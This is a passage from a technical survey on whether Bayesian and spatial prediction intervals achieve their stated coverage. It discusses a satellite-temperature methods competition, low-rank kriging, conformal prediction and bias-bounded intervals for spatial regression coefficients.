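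A related family of methods, predictive Bayesian inference, does not use a prior or likelihood. The analyst chooses a rule for simulating future observations from past ones, extends the data with a long simulated series, calculates the quantity of interest, and repeats. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, prove that the resulting intervals can have coverage close to zero if the rule misses relevant features of the data. For example, suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the rule simulates normal values with the same mean and variance. As data accumulate, the intervals for the 95th percentile will narrow around 2.64, while the true value is 3.00. The rule therefore acts much like a model, and Frazier and Wang propose a predictive check to detect such failures.

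### Whether Bayesians should care about coverage

All of these repairs assume that coverage is a reasonable standard for a Bayesian interval, as supporters of calibrated Bayes believe. George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need Bayesian methods to estimate a model's parameters and frequentist checks to criticise the model itself. Donald Rubin argued in 1984 that a statistician should reason as a Bayesian but test whether the resulting probabilities match real-world frequencies. Roderick Little built on this position in 2006, proposing Bayesian methods for inference under a given model and frequentist ideas for choosing and assessing models. Kim's survey study follows this approach and reports coverage without adjusting the models to improve it.

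*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) is stricter and recommends that anyone who uses Bayesian methods pragmatically, without a prior they can defend, should calibrate them to be valid at every parameter value. An analyst can check the sampling model against data but usually has no reliable way to check the prior. Calibrating this way avoids the problem, because a procedure valid at every parameter value is valid under any prior. This argument assumes that the sampling model is correct, so calibration protects against a bad prior but not against a wrong model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.

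Subjectivists, in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti and Dennis Lindley, reply that a posterior expresses what a person should believe given the observed data, so how an interval would perform on other data sets is irrelevant. A 95% interval means that the person considers 19 to 1 fair odds that the quantity lies inside. If those beliefs follow from the prior and the likelihood by the rules of probability, they are coherent regardless of the interval's coverage.

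Coherent beliefs don't contradict each other, but they can still be false. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who keeps receiving feedback must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, and so can't treat persistent miscalibration as a real possibility under the original beliefs. Most people who use a linear model don't believe that the world is exactly linear, so the model's posterior doesn't express their beliefs. The subjectivist defence is therefore strongest when the model includes every possibility the analyst takes seriously, and weakest when the model is a convenient approximation.

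Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, reject the usual interpretation altogether, mainly with machine learning in mind. They note that Bayes's rule solves an optimisation problem, the first of the two expressions above, and argue that nothing in that problem refers to uncertainty. In their view, the posterior is a set of weights for an ensemble of models, and a 95% interval is only a range that contains 95% of the weighted ensemble. They propose to judge a prior by the coverage of its predictive intervals, averaged over possible training sets and new cases, and to adjust the intervals on separate data, much as conformal prediction does.

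The optimisation argument alone is not convincing, because a distribution can both minimise an objective and be the correct conditional probability under a model. The posterior does both when the model is correct and the prior is justified. The point about large neural networks is stronger. Such a network may have at least as many parameters as observations, so the theorem that makes the prior unimportant in large samples doesn't apply. Few people have real beliefs about a network's individual weights either. With no meaningful prior and no guarantee that the data will outweigh whatever prior is chosen, predictive coverage is one of the few ways left to tell whether the intervals can be trusted.

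Another objection concerns parameters in particular. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a simulation study of models that predict patients' risks, argues that the regression coefficients of a wrong model have no counterpart in the population, so an interval has no true coefficient to contain, only a pseudo-true one defined by the model itself. The study therefore measures coverage of each patient's probability of the outcome. Müller likewise warns that inference about a pseudo-true value makes sense only if that value is still of interest. Andrews and colleagues find that a decision-maker should treat the pseudo-true value as the true one only under special assumptions, essentially that the model's error is negligible.

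This objection does not apply to every parameter in a wrong model. The average effect of a drug has a true value even if the analyst's equation is wrong, and an interval for the effect can miss that value. But the slope of a line fitted to a full sine wave describes only the fit. Before discussing a parameter's coverage, an analyst must say what the parameter refers to outside the model. This is also necessary for regression coefficients in spatial data.

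An observable outcome, such as tomorrow's rainfall, has a true value whatever model produced the forecast and whatever the forecaster thinks probability means. Predictive coverage should therefore matter to a subjectivist too. Someone who accepts 19 to 1 as fair odds should be willing to risk 19 pounds to win one on each outcome falling inside its 95% interval. If only 80% of outcomes do, that person will lose an average of three pounds a bet.

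## Satellite temperatures: twelve spatial methods on a simulated field and a real one

*A Case Study Competition Among Methods for Analyzing Large Spatial Data* (Heaton, Datta and colleagues, 2018) reports a contest that nearly separates two causes of under-coverage, faulty computation and a faulty model. Twelve research groups predicted temperatures hidden behind clouds, both in a field the organisers had simulated from a known model and in a real satellite image. Coverage of their 95% intervals ranged from 44% to 100% on the simulated field and from 36% to 97% on the real one.

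### Predicting a temperature from its neighbours

Eleven of the twelve methods are built around a Gaussian process, a model in which the values at any set of locations have a joint normal distribution. Its covariance function gives the covariance between the values at two locations. The simulated field had an exponential one,

$$C(d)=\sigma^2 e^{-d/\varphi},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the locations, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the field, and the range $\varphi$ sets how slowly the correlation fades. Each observation also has an independent component with variance $\tau^2$, called the nugget. It stands for measurement error and for variation at scales finer than the spacing of the data.

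Kriging is prediction from such a model. Let $\mathbf c$ hold the covariances between the new location and the observed ones, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the observations $\mathbf y$, nugget included. For a field with mean $\mu$, the prediction and its variance are

$$\hat y_0=\mu+\mathbf c^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mu),\qquad v_0=\sigma^2+\tau^2-\mathbf c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf c ,$$

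and the 95% interval is $\hat y_0\pm1.96\sqrt{v_0}$. The observed values do not appear in $v_0$. They affect the width only through the estimates of $\sigma^2$, $\tau^2$ and $\varphi$, so if the covariance function has the wrong form, the widths will be wrong at some distances however many observations there are.

In the simulated field, $\sigma^2$ was 16.40, $\tau^2$ was 0.05 and $\varphi$ was 4/3 of a degree of latitude or longitude, on a grid with steps of about a kilometre. If the only observation is one step away, $v_0$ is 0.33 and the interval extends 1.1 °C on either side of the prediction. If it is 30 steps away, $v_0$ is 5.7 and the interval extends 4.7 °C on either side. The width deep inside a cloud gap therefore depends mostly on the model's assumptions about distant points.

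Exact kriging was infeasible on most computers, so every group used some shortcut. With 105,569 observations, $\Sigma$ has 11 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of observations.

### Twelve groups and two fields

The real data were daytime land temperatures from NASA's Terra satellite, on a grid of 500 by 300 pixels in the south-central United States. The organisers picked 4 August 2016 because the sky was nearly clear and only 1.1% of pixels lacked a value. They then hid the 42,740 pixels that the clouds of 6 August would have covered, which left 105,569 for fitting.

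The organisers fitted a Gaussian process with a constant mean to 2,500 randomly chosen pixels of the real image, then simulated a complete grid from the fitted model. The groups could fit their methods to the same pixels as in the real image, which left 44,431 to predict. Each group wrote its own code without seeing the hidden values, and the organisers ran all the code on one computer. They asked the groups to use an exponential correlation and a nugget where their methods allowed.

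The published coverage figures are these:

| Method | How it saves computation | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDE approach | Triangular mesh, mostly zeros in the inverse covariance matrix | 100% | 97% |
| LatticeKrig | 136,000 local basis functions, sparse inverse covariance | 97% | 96% |
| Nearest-neighbour process | Conditions each value on 25 neighbours | 96% | 95% |
| Periodic embedding | Fast Fourier transforms on an enlarged grid | 97% | 93% |
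| Covariance tapering | Sets covariances between distant points to zero | 100% | 93% |
| Multiresolution approximation | Basis functions on nested subregions | 93% | 92% |
| Metakriging | Combines fits to 30 random subsets | 99% | 89% |
| Spatial partitioning | Treats blocks of about 6,000 points as independent, given shared terms | 86% | 86% |
| Local approximate process | Fits a small model of 50 points for each prediction | 90% | 83% |
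| Predictive process | Represents the field by its values at 196 points | 89% | 83% |
| Fixed rank kriging | Represents the field by 475 basis functions | 84% | 79% |
| Gapfill | Quantile regression on nearby pixels, no Gaussian process | 44% | 36% |

A 2017 preprint with the same title, by Heaton, Datta and colleagues, listed thirteen entries because it included two versions of the nearest-neighbour process. Only the predictive process has different coverage in the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, its coverage was 77% on the simulated field and 75% on the real one. The published run was four times as fast and used ten processor cores instead of one. Its coverage was 12 points higher on the simulated field and 8 points higher on the real one, although its prediction errors were larger on both.

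### Reading the two columns as a test

A method that can use the exponential covariance has the right model for the simulated field. If its intervals under-cover there, the cause must be the approximation, the parameter estimates, or chance. A further drop in coverage on the real field suggests misspecification. On this reading, the local approximate process loses 5 points of coverage to its approximation and 7 more to the wrong model, while partitioning loses 9 points to its approximation and none to the model.

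If a method's intervals were too wide on the simulated field, its drop in coverage on the real one can greatly understate how much its errors grew relative to its stated uncertainty. Metakriging's intervals covered 99% of the simulated field, probably because each of its 30 fits used a thirtieth of the data and so overstated the uncertainty of the combined prediction. They covered 89% of the real field. If errors are normal and centred on zero, they were about 0.76 times as large as the intervals allowed for on the simulated field and 1.23 times as large on the real one, so they grew by a factor of 1.6 relative to the stated uncertainty. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 for the local approximate process.

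Steady coverage also doesn't show that the model is right. The nearest-neighbour process covered 96% on the simulated field and 95% on the real one, but its root-mean-square error rose from 0.88 to 1.64 °C. Every method in the table had an error 1.8 to 2.6 times as large on the real field. The simulated field used parameters estimated from the real image, so the errors should have been similar if the exponential model described that image well. Heaton and colleagues attribute the difference to misspecification. The methods that kept their coverage presumably estimated larger or rougher variation from the real data and widened their intervals to match, as happened with the straight line fitted to a sine curve.

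The columns also do not compare the same model on two data sets, because the groups used a constant mean on the simulated field and a linear trend in latitude and longitude on the real one. Fixed rank kriging and Gapfill cannot reproduce an exponential covariance well, as Heaton and colleagues note, so their shortfall on the simulated field already includes some misspecification. Gapfill is also designed for sequences of images. Here it had one image and twelve shifted copies of it in place of other days, so its 44% coverage is poor evidence of how it performs on real sequences.

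The groups' choices also affected coverage. Nobody standardised the time each group spent on tuning, and the intervals from the two runs of the predictive process covered 77% and 89% of the same simulated pixels, so each row of the table describes one implementation of a method.

Each column also comes from a single field. Coverage is computed over more than 40,000 pixels, but their errors are strongly correlated within a gap, and one gap in the real image holds most of the hidden pixels. Castruccio (2026), in *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, groups the pixels into 50 compact blocks to estimate the uncertainty of accuracy scores. In the worst case, where the intervals cover either every pixel in a block or none, the standard error of 95% coverage would be 3.1 points. The difference between 96% and 95% would then be well within sampling error,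 and a fall from 90% to 83% would be only suggestive, but Gapfill's failure would still be clear. Heaton and colleagues likewise warn against ranking methods on one simulated and one real data set. They do count 89% and 90% on the simulated field as near nominal, which seems generous, since intervals with 89% coverage miss 11% of outcomes when they should miss 5%.

Castruccio's study is a partial replication. It tested 25 methods, from kriging to neural networks pretrained on tables of data, on both fields with the same hidden pixels. On the simulated field, the 90% intervals from kriging and Gaussian processes had roughly the right coverage, while those from every other family had too little. On the real field, every family had too little coverage, but kriging and Gaussian processes had the smallest shortfall. This supports the view that the real field breaks assumptions that the simulated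 one satisfies, though the evidence still comes from the same two fields.

### How low-rank methods lose variance

The predictive process and fixed rank kriging are low-rank methods. They describe a field of 150,000 pixels with a few hundred numbers, which makes the matrices small enough to invert. The predictive process uses the field's values $\mathbf w_*$ at a set of chosen points, called knots, and replaces the field $w(s)$ everywhere else with its kriging prediction from those knots:

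$$\tilde w(s)=\mathbf c_*(s)^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mathbf w_* .$$

Here $\Sigma_*$ is the covariance matrix of the values at the knots and $\mathbf c_*(s)$ holds their covariances with $w(s)$. A prediction varies less than the thing it predicts. By the law of total variance,

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{field}}=\underbrace{\mathbf c_*^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mathbf c_*}_{\text{kept}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2-\mathbf c_*^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mathbf c_*}_{\text{lost}} .$$

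The lost part is the uncertainty about the field at $s$ that would remain if we knew the field's value at every knot. This uncertainty is zero at a knot and largest midway between knots.

The group in the competition used 14 by 14 knots, about a third of a degree apart from east to west and a fifth from north to south. With the simulated field's parameters, the four surrounding knots leave about 12% of the variance unexplained at the centre of a cell, or 1.9 out of 16.4, which is much larger than the nugget of 0.05. If the model knows the true parameters and has enough data to estimate the field precisely at the knots, it gives a new observation at that spot a standard deviation of about 0.22 °C. The errors actually have a standard deviation of about 1.4 °C, so the model's 95% interval covers about 25% of outcomes. In practice, the estimated nugget would grow to absorb some of the unexplained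 variance.

The remedy is a fine-scale term $\xi(s)$, independent from place to place, whose variance equals the lost part:

$$w(s)\approx\tilde w(s)+\xi(s),\qquad \xi(s)\sim N\big(0,\ \sigma^2-\mathbf c_*^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mathbf c_*\big).$$

The total variance at every point is then $\sigma^2$ again. Heaton and colleagues credit this correction to Finley and co-workers in 2009, and the competition entry included it. Fixed rank kriging also has a fine-scale term and estimates its variance from the data. Both methods still under-covered on the simulated field, so lost variance cannot fully explain their shortfall.

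The correction restores the variance but not the correlation. In the real process, the part that the knots miss is nearly the same at two adjacent pixels. The fine-scale term makes this part independent from pixel to pixel, so a visible pixel cannot help predict it at the hidden pixel beside it. Low-rank predictions are therefore poor at short range. On the simulated field, the predictive process had a root-mean-square error of 1.43 °C, against 0.88 °C for the nearest-neighbour process. Intervals for the mean temperature of a patch will also be too narrow, as in the soil survey, because the model treats correlated deviations as independent. More knots reduce both problems but take longer to compute.

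### Finding out where intervals fail

The simplest diagnostic is a map of the misses. Castruccio mapped the errors of the best method from each family on the real image and found that all of them underestimated temperatures in one large, hot gap in the north. That bias dominates the calibration of every method he tried. For the median method, 21% of hidden pixels fell beyond even the extrapolated tails of the predictive distribution. Kriging's figures are relatively good partly because its intervals are wide enough to cover the true temperatures despite the bias.

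Standardised residuals help to show whether the stated widths and the assumed correlation are right. For each held-out pixel, the analyst divides the prediction error by its predicted standard deviation to get $z_i$, which should have mean 0 and variance 1. The empirical variogram then averages squared differences between pairs of residuals a distance $h$ apart:

$$\hat\gamma(h)=\frac{1}{2|N(h)|}\sum_{(i,j)\in N(h)}(z_i-z_j)^2 ,$$

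where $N(h)$ is the set of such pairs. For uncorrelated residuals with the right variance, it is flat at 1. A curve that levels off at 2 means that errors have twice the variance that the model gave them, and one that starts low and climbs means that nearby errors resemble each other.

Moran's I condenses this resemblance into one number. With weights $w_{ij}$ equal to 1 for neighbouring pixels and 0 otherwise,

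$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(z_i-\bar z)(z_j-\bar z)}{\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

Moran's I averages $-1/(n-1)$, which is close to zero, when residuals are uncorrelated, and it is positive when neighbouring residuals are alike. It does not measure whether the intervals are wide enough. If every error doubled while the intervals stayed the same, coverage of 95% intervals would fall from 95% to 67%, but Moran's I would not change because the factor of two cancels. A constant bias cancels too. An analyst who relies on Moran's I alone can therefore approve a model whose intervals are far too narrow everywhere.

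Residuals can be correlated even when the model is perfect. Two adjacent pixels deep in a gap share most of their prediction error because the same distant data inform both. A fair test compares the observed correlation with the correlation the model predicts. One way is to simulate the hidden values from the fitted model, compute the variogram or Moran's I for each simulation, and see whether the observed value is unusual among them. Another is to transform the errors with the model's joint predictive covariance, which should make them independent, and check whether they are. Neither check is available for methods such as the local approximate process, which make each prediction separately and provide no joint covariance.

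Breaking the results down by distance to the nearest observation takes little work and is often more useful than a global statistic. In the simulated field, 81% of hidden pixels were within about nine grid steps of a visible one. A method with 95% coverage for those pixels and 70% for the rest would still report 90% overall. Heaton and colleagues published accuracy by distance, but not coverage. Their most accurate methods differed little near the data and more as distance grew. Fixed rank kriging was weak at short range but competitive across large gaps. Castruccio found that pixels more than seven steps inside a gap made up a fifth of the real test set and about two-fifths of the squared error.

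### Random folds, blocks and cloud-shaped holes

An analyst with no hidden test set has to create one, and the choice of held-out points determines the distances over which predictions are tested. If the analyst holds out random pixels from a satellite image, nearly every one has an observed pixel next to it, so the test provides little information about coverage in gaps. Blocked cross-validation holds out whole patches instead.

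Map makers disagree about whether to hold out random points or spatial blocks. Ecologists who work from clustered field plots tend to favour blocks, because most of their map lies far from any plot and random folds test only the easy predictions between neighbouring plots. Survey statisticians object that a map's accuracy is an average over its whole area. If the sample locations are a random sample of that area, so are randomly held-out points, and they estimate the average coverage with little bias. Blocks would test distances that rarely occur on the map and make a good model look bad. The two groups mostly have different samples in mind, though blocks may be too hard a test even for a clustered sample, where random folds are too easy.

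Castruccio's results favour matching the folds to the prediction task. The matching rule compares the distances from the points to be predicted to the nearest data with the distances from the held-out points to the nearest data left for fitting. On the real image, the mismatch, in units of the average prediction distance, was 0.84 for random folds, whose held-out points were too close to the data, and 8.0 for blocks. Holding out pixels under shifted copies of the cloud pattern reduced it to 0.14. Where the points to be predicted were scattered among the data, random folds matched best by a wide margin.

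The shape of the holes also affected which methods looked good. With cloud-shaped holes, the rank correlation between cross-validation error and error on the hidden pixels was 0.73. With blocks, in an earlier set of runs that also differed in other ways, it was −0.35, so methods that did worse on the hidden pixels tended to look better in cross-validation. Even with cloud-shaped holes, cross-validation errors were typically 21% lower than errors on the hidden pixels, so the holes were too easy to fill.

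Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia have since held several competitions with simulated fields, and the results show how much coverage depends on where the test points lie. *The Second Competition on Spatial Statistics for Large Datasets* (2022) reports that the 2021 contest had fields of up to a million locations and attracted 21 teams. The next contest attracted 14. In the KAUST contests that Castruccio re-entered, the test points lay among the training points. Across these fields and three older data sets with the same kind of layout, 27 in all, the 90% intervals of most families of methods had median coverage of 90% to 93%. Generative models were the exception, with a median of 80% and a low of 15%. Under-coverage was widespread only on the two fields with cloud gaps.

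*Exploring the Efficacy of Statistical and Deep Learning Methods* (2023) describes two test sets that the organisers of KAUST's 2023 competition supplied. One was patterned like the training data, and the other was spread evenly over the whole area, including large parts with no training data. Scoring both would show how far coverage at locations distributed like the training data carries over to the rest of the map.

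### Changing the covariance or the tails

A stationary model assumes that the covariance between two points depends only on their separation. Temperature often violates this assumption, since it may change abruptly in hills and hardly at all over a plain. A non-stationary covariance lets the variance, the range or the nugget vary from place to place, for instance by replacing $\sigma^2\rho(d)$ with $\sigma(s)\,\sigma(s')\,\rho(s,s')$. Another approach stretches and squeezes the map until a stationary model fits. Either approach can correct intervals that are too wide where temperature varies little and too narrow where it varies a lot, errors that can cancel out in the overall coverage.

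These more flexible models have more parameters and are harder to fit. Castruccio included one model of the stretching kind, a deep compositional spatial model. It failed numerically on 11 of 29 test fields, including both that the organisers had simulated as non-stationary. On two small real data sets, its 90% intervals covered only 57% and 63%. On the satellite image, it took two hours and was no better calibrated than ordinary kriging, which took minutes at most. One implementation is weak evidence against a whole class of models, but these results show that a more flexible covariance doesn't guarantee better coverage.

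Heavier-tailed errors, a common suggestion when intervals miss too often, are the answer less often than one might think. Suppose errors follow a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very heavy tails, and the analyst fits a normal distribution with the correct variance. The 99% interval then covers only 97.9%, but the 95% interval covers 95.7%, the 90% interval 93.5% and the 50% interval 67%. Heavy tails inflate the estimated variance, which makes all but the most extreme intervals too wide. If 95% intervals cover well under 95%, heavy tails alone are an unlikely cause unless the variance estimate ignores the outliers.

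*Valid model-free spatial prediction* (Mao, Martin and Reich, 2020) reports this pattern in a simulation that cubed a Gaussian field to give it heavy tails. On a grid of 400 points, ordinary kriging's 90% intervals covered 93.7% of outcomes and were about 37% wider than those of a method that adapted to the errors. A $t$ distribution would therefore mainly narrow the central intervals and widen the 99% interval.

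Neither change would have corrected the predictions in the hot northern gap, because a covariance function describes variation around the mean and one day's image holds no temperatures from inside the gap. A covariate that explains why the north was hot might help, as might images of the same area on other days. Castruccio tested the value of past data in a separate pilot on daily rain and snow over the Alps. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates random samples, predicted the distribution of precipitation clearly better than kriging did when trained on ten or more years of past fields.

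### Conformal prediction and what it assumes

Conformal prediction takes the widths of its intervals from observed errors instead of from the model. In the split version, the analyst

1. divides the data into a fitting set and a calibration set of $m$ points,
2. fits any model to the fitting set,
3. computes the absolute prediction error at each calibration point, and
4. takes the $k$th smallest of these errors as the half-width of every new interval, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$.

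With 166 calibration points and a nominal level of 90%, $k$ is 151. The guarantee requires only that the $m$ calibration errors and the new error be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 167, so its chance of being among the lowest 151 is 151/167, or 90.4%. This coverage holds even if the model is badly wrong, although the intervals will then be wide.

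Spatial errors can be exchangeable even when they are correlated. Mao and colleagues prove that they are exchangeable when the locations, including the one to be predicted, are an independent random sample from the region. Their global conformal method divides each error by its kriging standard deviation so that intervals widen farther from the data. To test it, they set the kriging parameters 50% too high or too low. The coverage of ordinary 90% kriging intervals then ranged from 82.8% to 95.1%, while that of the conformal intervals stayed at 89.7%.

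That coverage is an average over the region, so the intervals may still be too narrow in the hills and too wide on the plain. *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* (2024) adds assumptions because, as a general result shows, no method can guarantee the right coverage at every location without them. The local method of Mao and colleagues assumes that the field is continuous apart from local noise, which makes errors near the target nearly exchangeable with the error at the target, and it gives nearby calibration points more weight. In a simulation where spatial correlation was stronger in the east than in the west, the method's coverage stayed near 90% across the map. Its guarantee is approximate and relies on observations becoming dense around the target, so it doesn't apply in the middle of a cloud gap.

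In *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, Sen and Saha (2026) consider a layout that breaks exchangeability, with all the calibration points in a small patch far from the targets. The global method's 90% intervals covered only 85%, because the calibration errors were closely related to each other but hardly related to the errors at the targets. The local method had so few relevant points that a quarter of its intervals were infinite.

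Their own method puts the calibration points in a sequence, with the target last, and predicts each point from the fitting data and all the points before it. It then divides each error by its predicted standard deviation. If the covariance is right and the errors have an elliptical distribution (a family that includes the normal and the $t$), the scaled errors are exchangeable for any layout of points. Coverage in the distant-patch test was 91%. The method regains the guarantee by assuming a correct covariance, an assumption that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid.

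Their block-holdout test most resembles the satellite problem. Unlike the targets, the calibration points had close neighbours in the fitting set, so an error in the estimated range affected the two groups differently. All four conformal methods under-covered, at 85% to 88%. For a cloudy image, an analyst could calibrate on pixels under shifted copies of the cloud pattern, so that calibration and target pixels are at similar distances from the fitting data, but no theorem guarantees the result. Some forecasters update the half-width as outcomes arrive, which is impossible with a single image.

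Sen and Saha then applied the methods to annual concentrations of fine particles at 723 air-quality monitors across the United States. When they held out random monitors, the new method's 90% intervals had 89.8% coverage overall, compared with 88.7% for the global method and 89.2% for the local method. But among the 20% of held-out monitors nearest to a monitor used for fitting, coverage for the global and local methods was 7 to 8 points short. When Sen and Saha held out whole states, coverage was 87% to 88% for all three methods.

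Coverage varied much more between states than the average over them shows. In 19 states or similar regions with at least 16 monitors, Sen and Saha used half of the held-out monitors to estimate how large the errors were relative to the intervals, then used that ratio to predict coverage at the other half. In the six regions with the highest ratios, errors were on average 1.38 times as large as the intervals allowed for. Predicted coverage there was 77% and actual coverage was 74%. In the seven regions with the lowest ratios, predicted coverage was 99% and actual coverage was 98%. The check doesn't require knowing the true covariance, but it does require measurements inside the region, so it can't be used in a cloud gap, where there are none.

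## Tree cover and slope: regression coefficients from spatial data

Nobody observes the true value of a regression coefficient, such as the rise in tree cover with each degree of terrain slope, so researchers can't check its interval the way they check a prediction interval against a held-out temperature. Accurate predictions don't prove that the coefficient is right, since the spatial part of a model can compensate for a wrong one. Researchers can therefore measure a coefficient's coverage only in simulations, or on real data with a stand-in for the truth.

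Burt, Berlinghieri and colleagues (2025) did both in *Lipschitz-Driven Inference*. They compared six kinds of interval in a common situation, where the data come from some places and the question concerns others. For example, a health agency might have birth weights for some municipalities and want to know how birth weight relates to air pollution in the rest. Most of the six are confidence intervals, but the ordinary least-squares interval is also a Bayesian credible interval under a flat prior.

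### A coefficient that depends on the map

When a relationship is curved, a straight line only summarises it, and the best line depends on where the points lie. Burt and colleagues define the true coefficients as those that fit best at the target locations, the places the question is about. If target $m$ has covariates $x^*_m$ and expected response $f(s^*_m)$, the true coefficients are

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(f(s^*_m)-\theta^\top x^*_m\big)^2 .$$

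This is a pseudo-true value, but for the target locations instead of the locations that supplied the data.

Their first simulation scatters 300 data points over a square whose coordinates $s_1$ and $s_2$ run from −1 to 1. The covariate is $x=s_1+s_2$, and the response is $x+\tfrac12(s_1^2+s_2^2)$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. Over the whole square, the quadratic term rises equally on all sides of the centre, so the best coefficient of $x$ is 1. Over a smaller square centred at $(c,c)$, the best coefficient is $1+c$. If $c$ is 0.2, the interval should contain 1.2, but the least-squares interval extends only about 0.03 either side of an estimate near 1.

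Burt and colleagues tried eight shifts of the target area, with 250 simulated data sets for each. Intervals from ordinary least squares, the sandwich formula and generalised least squares covered the true coefficient 0% of the time at every shift. The sandwich formula corrects only an interval's width, and these intervals were centred on the wrong value. Importance weighting, which gives data points more weight where targets are dense, came close to 95% coverage without a shift, but its coverage fell with any shift.

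Credible intervals from a Gaussian process model reached 95% coverage, but they were much wider than those from the new method that Burt and colleagues propose. The Gaussian process model adds a free-form smooth surface to the linear term. Its intervals are probably wide because the covariate in this simulation is itself a smooth surface, so many combinations of coefficient and surface fit the data about equally well.

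In a second simulation, with 10,000 data points and three covariates, the rival methods tested were ordinary least squares, the sandwich formula and importance weighting, and none exceeded 30% coverage, even without a shift. The comparison omits the only rival that had worked, because generalised least squares and the Gaussian process would have needed further approximations at that size.

The intervals fail without a shift partly because Burt and colleagues define the true coefficient for 100 particular locations, not for the region those locations came from. In the one-covariate design, the best coefficient for 100 randomly scattered targets typically differs by about 0.03 from the value for the whole square. Sandwich intervals narrow around the value for the whole square, so they would cover the targets' coefficient about 70% of the time with 300 data points and 17% with 10,000. An analyst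 who wanted the value for the whole square would not count these as misses.

There are good reasons to define the truth this way. Government agencies choose sites for air-quality monitors deliberately, not at random, and some questions concern only a few named towns. But two analysts with different lists of towns are then estimating different numbers, so a coverage figure for one list may not apply to the other.

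### Tree cover in the western United States

The real data were 983 satellite images, hand-labelled for the percentage of tree cover. The covariates were elevation, terrain slope and an aridity index (the ratio of precipitation to evapotranspiration). Burt and colleagues chose 133 sites in the West as targets. They then drew 170 of the other 850 sites at random, fitted every method, and repeated the draw 250 times. On average, only about 27 of the 170 sites would have been in the West.

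As a stand-in for the true coefficient, they used the one they got by fitting the same regression to tree cover measured at the targets, data the methods had not used. The stand-in has sampling error too, so they computed an interval for the difference between it and each method's estimate, and counted a hit if the interval contained zero. They expect this to overstate coverage, because it probably allows for too much error in the stand-in. They also calculated coverage as if the stand-in were exact, which should understate coverage.

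By the more lenient measure, the new method reached 95% coverage for all three coefficients. Every other method covered at most 54% for terrain slope, including the Gaussian process that had done well in simulation. The methods differed less with 118 targets in the Southeast. There, all the other methods except importance weighting were at or near 95% for aridity and terrain slope, but all of them fell short for elevation. When the stand-in was treated as exact, the other methods fell short on all three coefficients, so the results for aridity and terrain slope depend on whether it is treated that way.

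The 250 repeats are also less informative than 250 independent data sets because they share the same 133 targets and their data come from the same 850 sites. If chance made the stand-in for terrain slope unusually high, it was unusually high in every repeat. The 54% is strong evidence of a problem with one coefficient in one region, but it doesn't estimate how often such intervals fail in general.

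### Bounding the bias

The new method gives each target the response measured at the nearest data point, then regresses these responses on the targets' covariates. It doesn't use the covariates at the data points, so it works even where nobody recorded them.

The resulting estimate $\hat\theta$ of any one coefficient is a weighted sum of measured responses. Let $w_m$ be the weight that the regression gives to target $m$, and $v_n$ the total weight of the targets that borrow from data point $n$. The error then splits into two parts:

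$$\theta^*-\hat\theta=\underbrace{\sum_m w_m f(s^*_m)-\sum_n v_n f(s_n)}_{\text{bias}}-\underbrace{\sum_n v_n\varepsilon_n}_{\text{noise}} .$$

If the measurement errors $\varepsilon_n$ are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise is normal with standard deviation $c=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_n v_n^2}$. The bias is a fixed unknown number. To limit it, Burt and colleagues assume that the expected response changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition). Substituting the expected response at one location for that at another a distance $d$ away then introduces an error of at most $Ld$. They use a linear program to find the largest bias, $B$, that any surface obeying this limit can produce.

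The 95% interval is $\hat\theta\pm(B+c\Delta)$. The multiplier $\Delta$ is 1.96 when $B$ is zero and falls to 1.645 when $B$ is much larger than $c$, because a large bias can make the interval miss on only one side, and the whole 5% allowance for misses can go to that side. More data shrink $B$ only if they come from nearer the targets, so the interval cannot shrink to a single value that fits the sampled locations but not the targets. Coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% at any sample size if $\sigma$ is known, but only in large samples if $\sigma$ is estimated.

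The guarantee depends on $L$, which the data cannot fully determine, because measurements at two sites 50 kilometres apart don't show how abruptly tree cover changes between them. Burt and colleagues advise using subject knowledge to choose a plausible value and then raising it. For tree cover they chose 0.2 percentage points per kilometre. At 0.1, coverage for aridity fell to 89%, and it was lower still at smaller values. Above 0.5, the intervals became noticeably wider.

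Coverage can remain high even when $L$ is too small. In the first simulation, the smallest valid value was about 2.8, but coverage was 100% for every value tried from 0.1 to 10. When $L$ is too small, the surface is too flat to follow the real variation, so the method treats that variation as noise and widens the interval. Coverage of 100% also means the intervals were wider than necessary.

Taken literally, a limit of 0.2 points per kilometre on how fast tree cover changes is false in many forests, because cover can drop by tens of points within a hundred metres at the edge of a clearing. The method has to treat such jumps as noise, which is reasonable if they are unrelated from site to site, but not if, for example, clearings are concentrated on gentle slopes. Readers can dispute the limit because it is stated, whereas the usual interval assumes zero bias and analysts rarely say so.

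### Binary and count data

Many spatial questions concern outcomes such as whether a person has a disease or how many patients a hospital admits. The noise in such data varies from place to place, which the original method does not allow. *Wrong Model, Right Uncertainty* (Burt, Berlinghieri and Broderick, 2025) extends that method to logistic regression and similar models.

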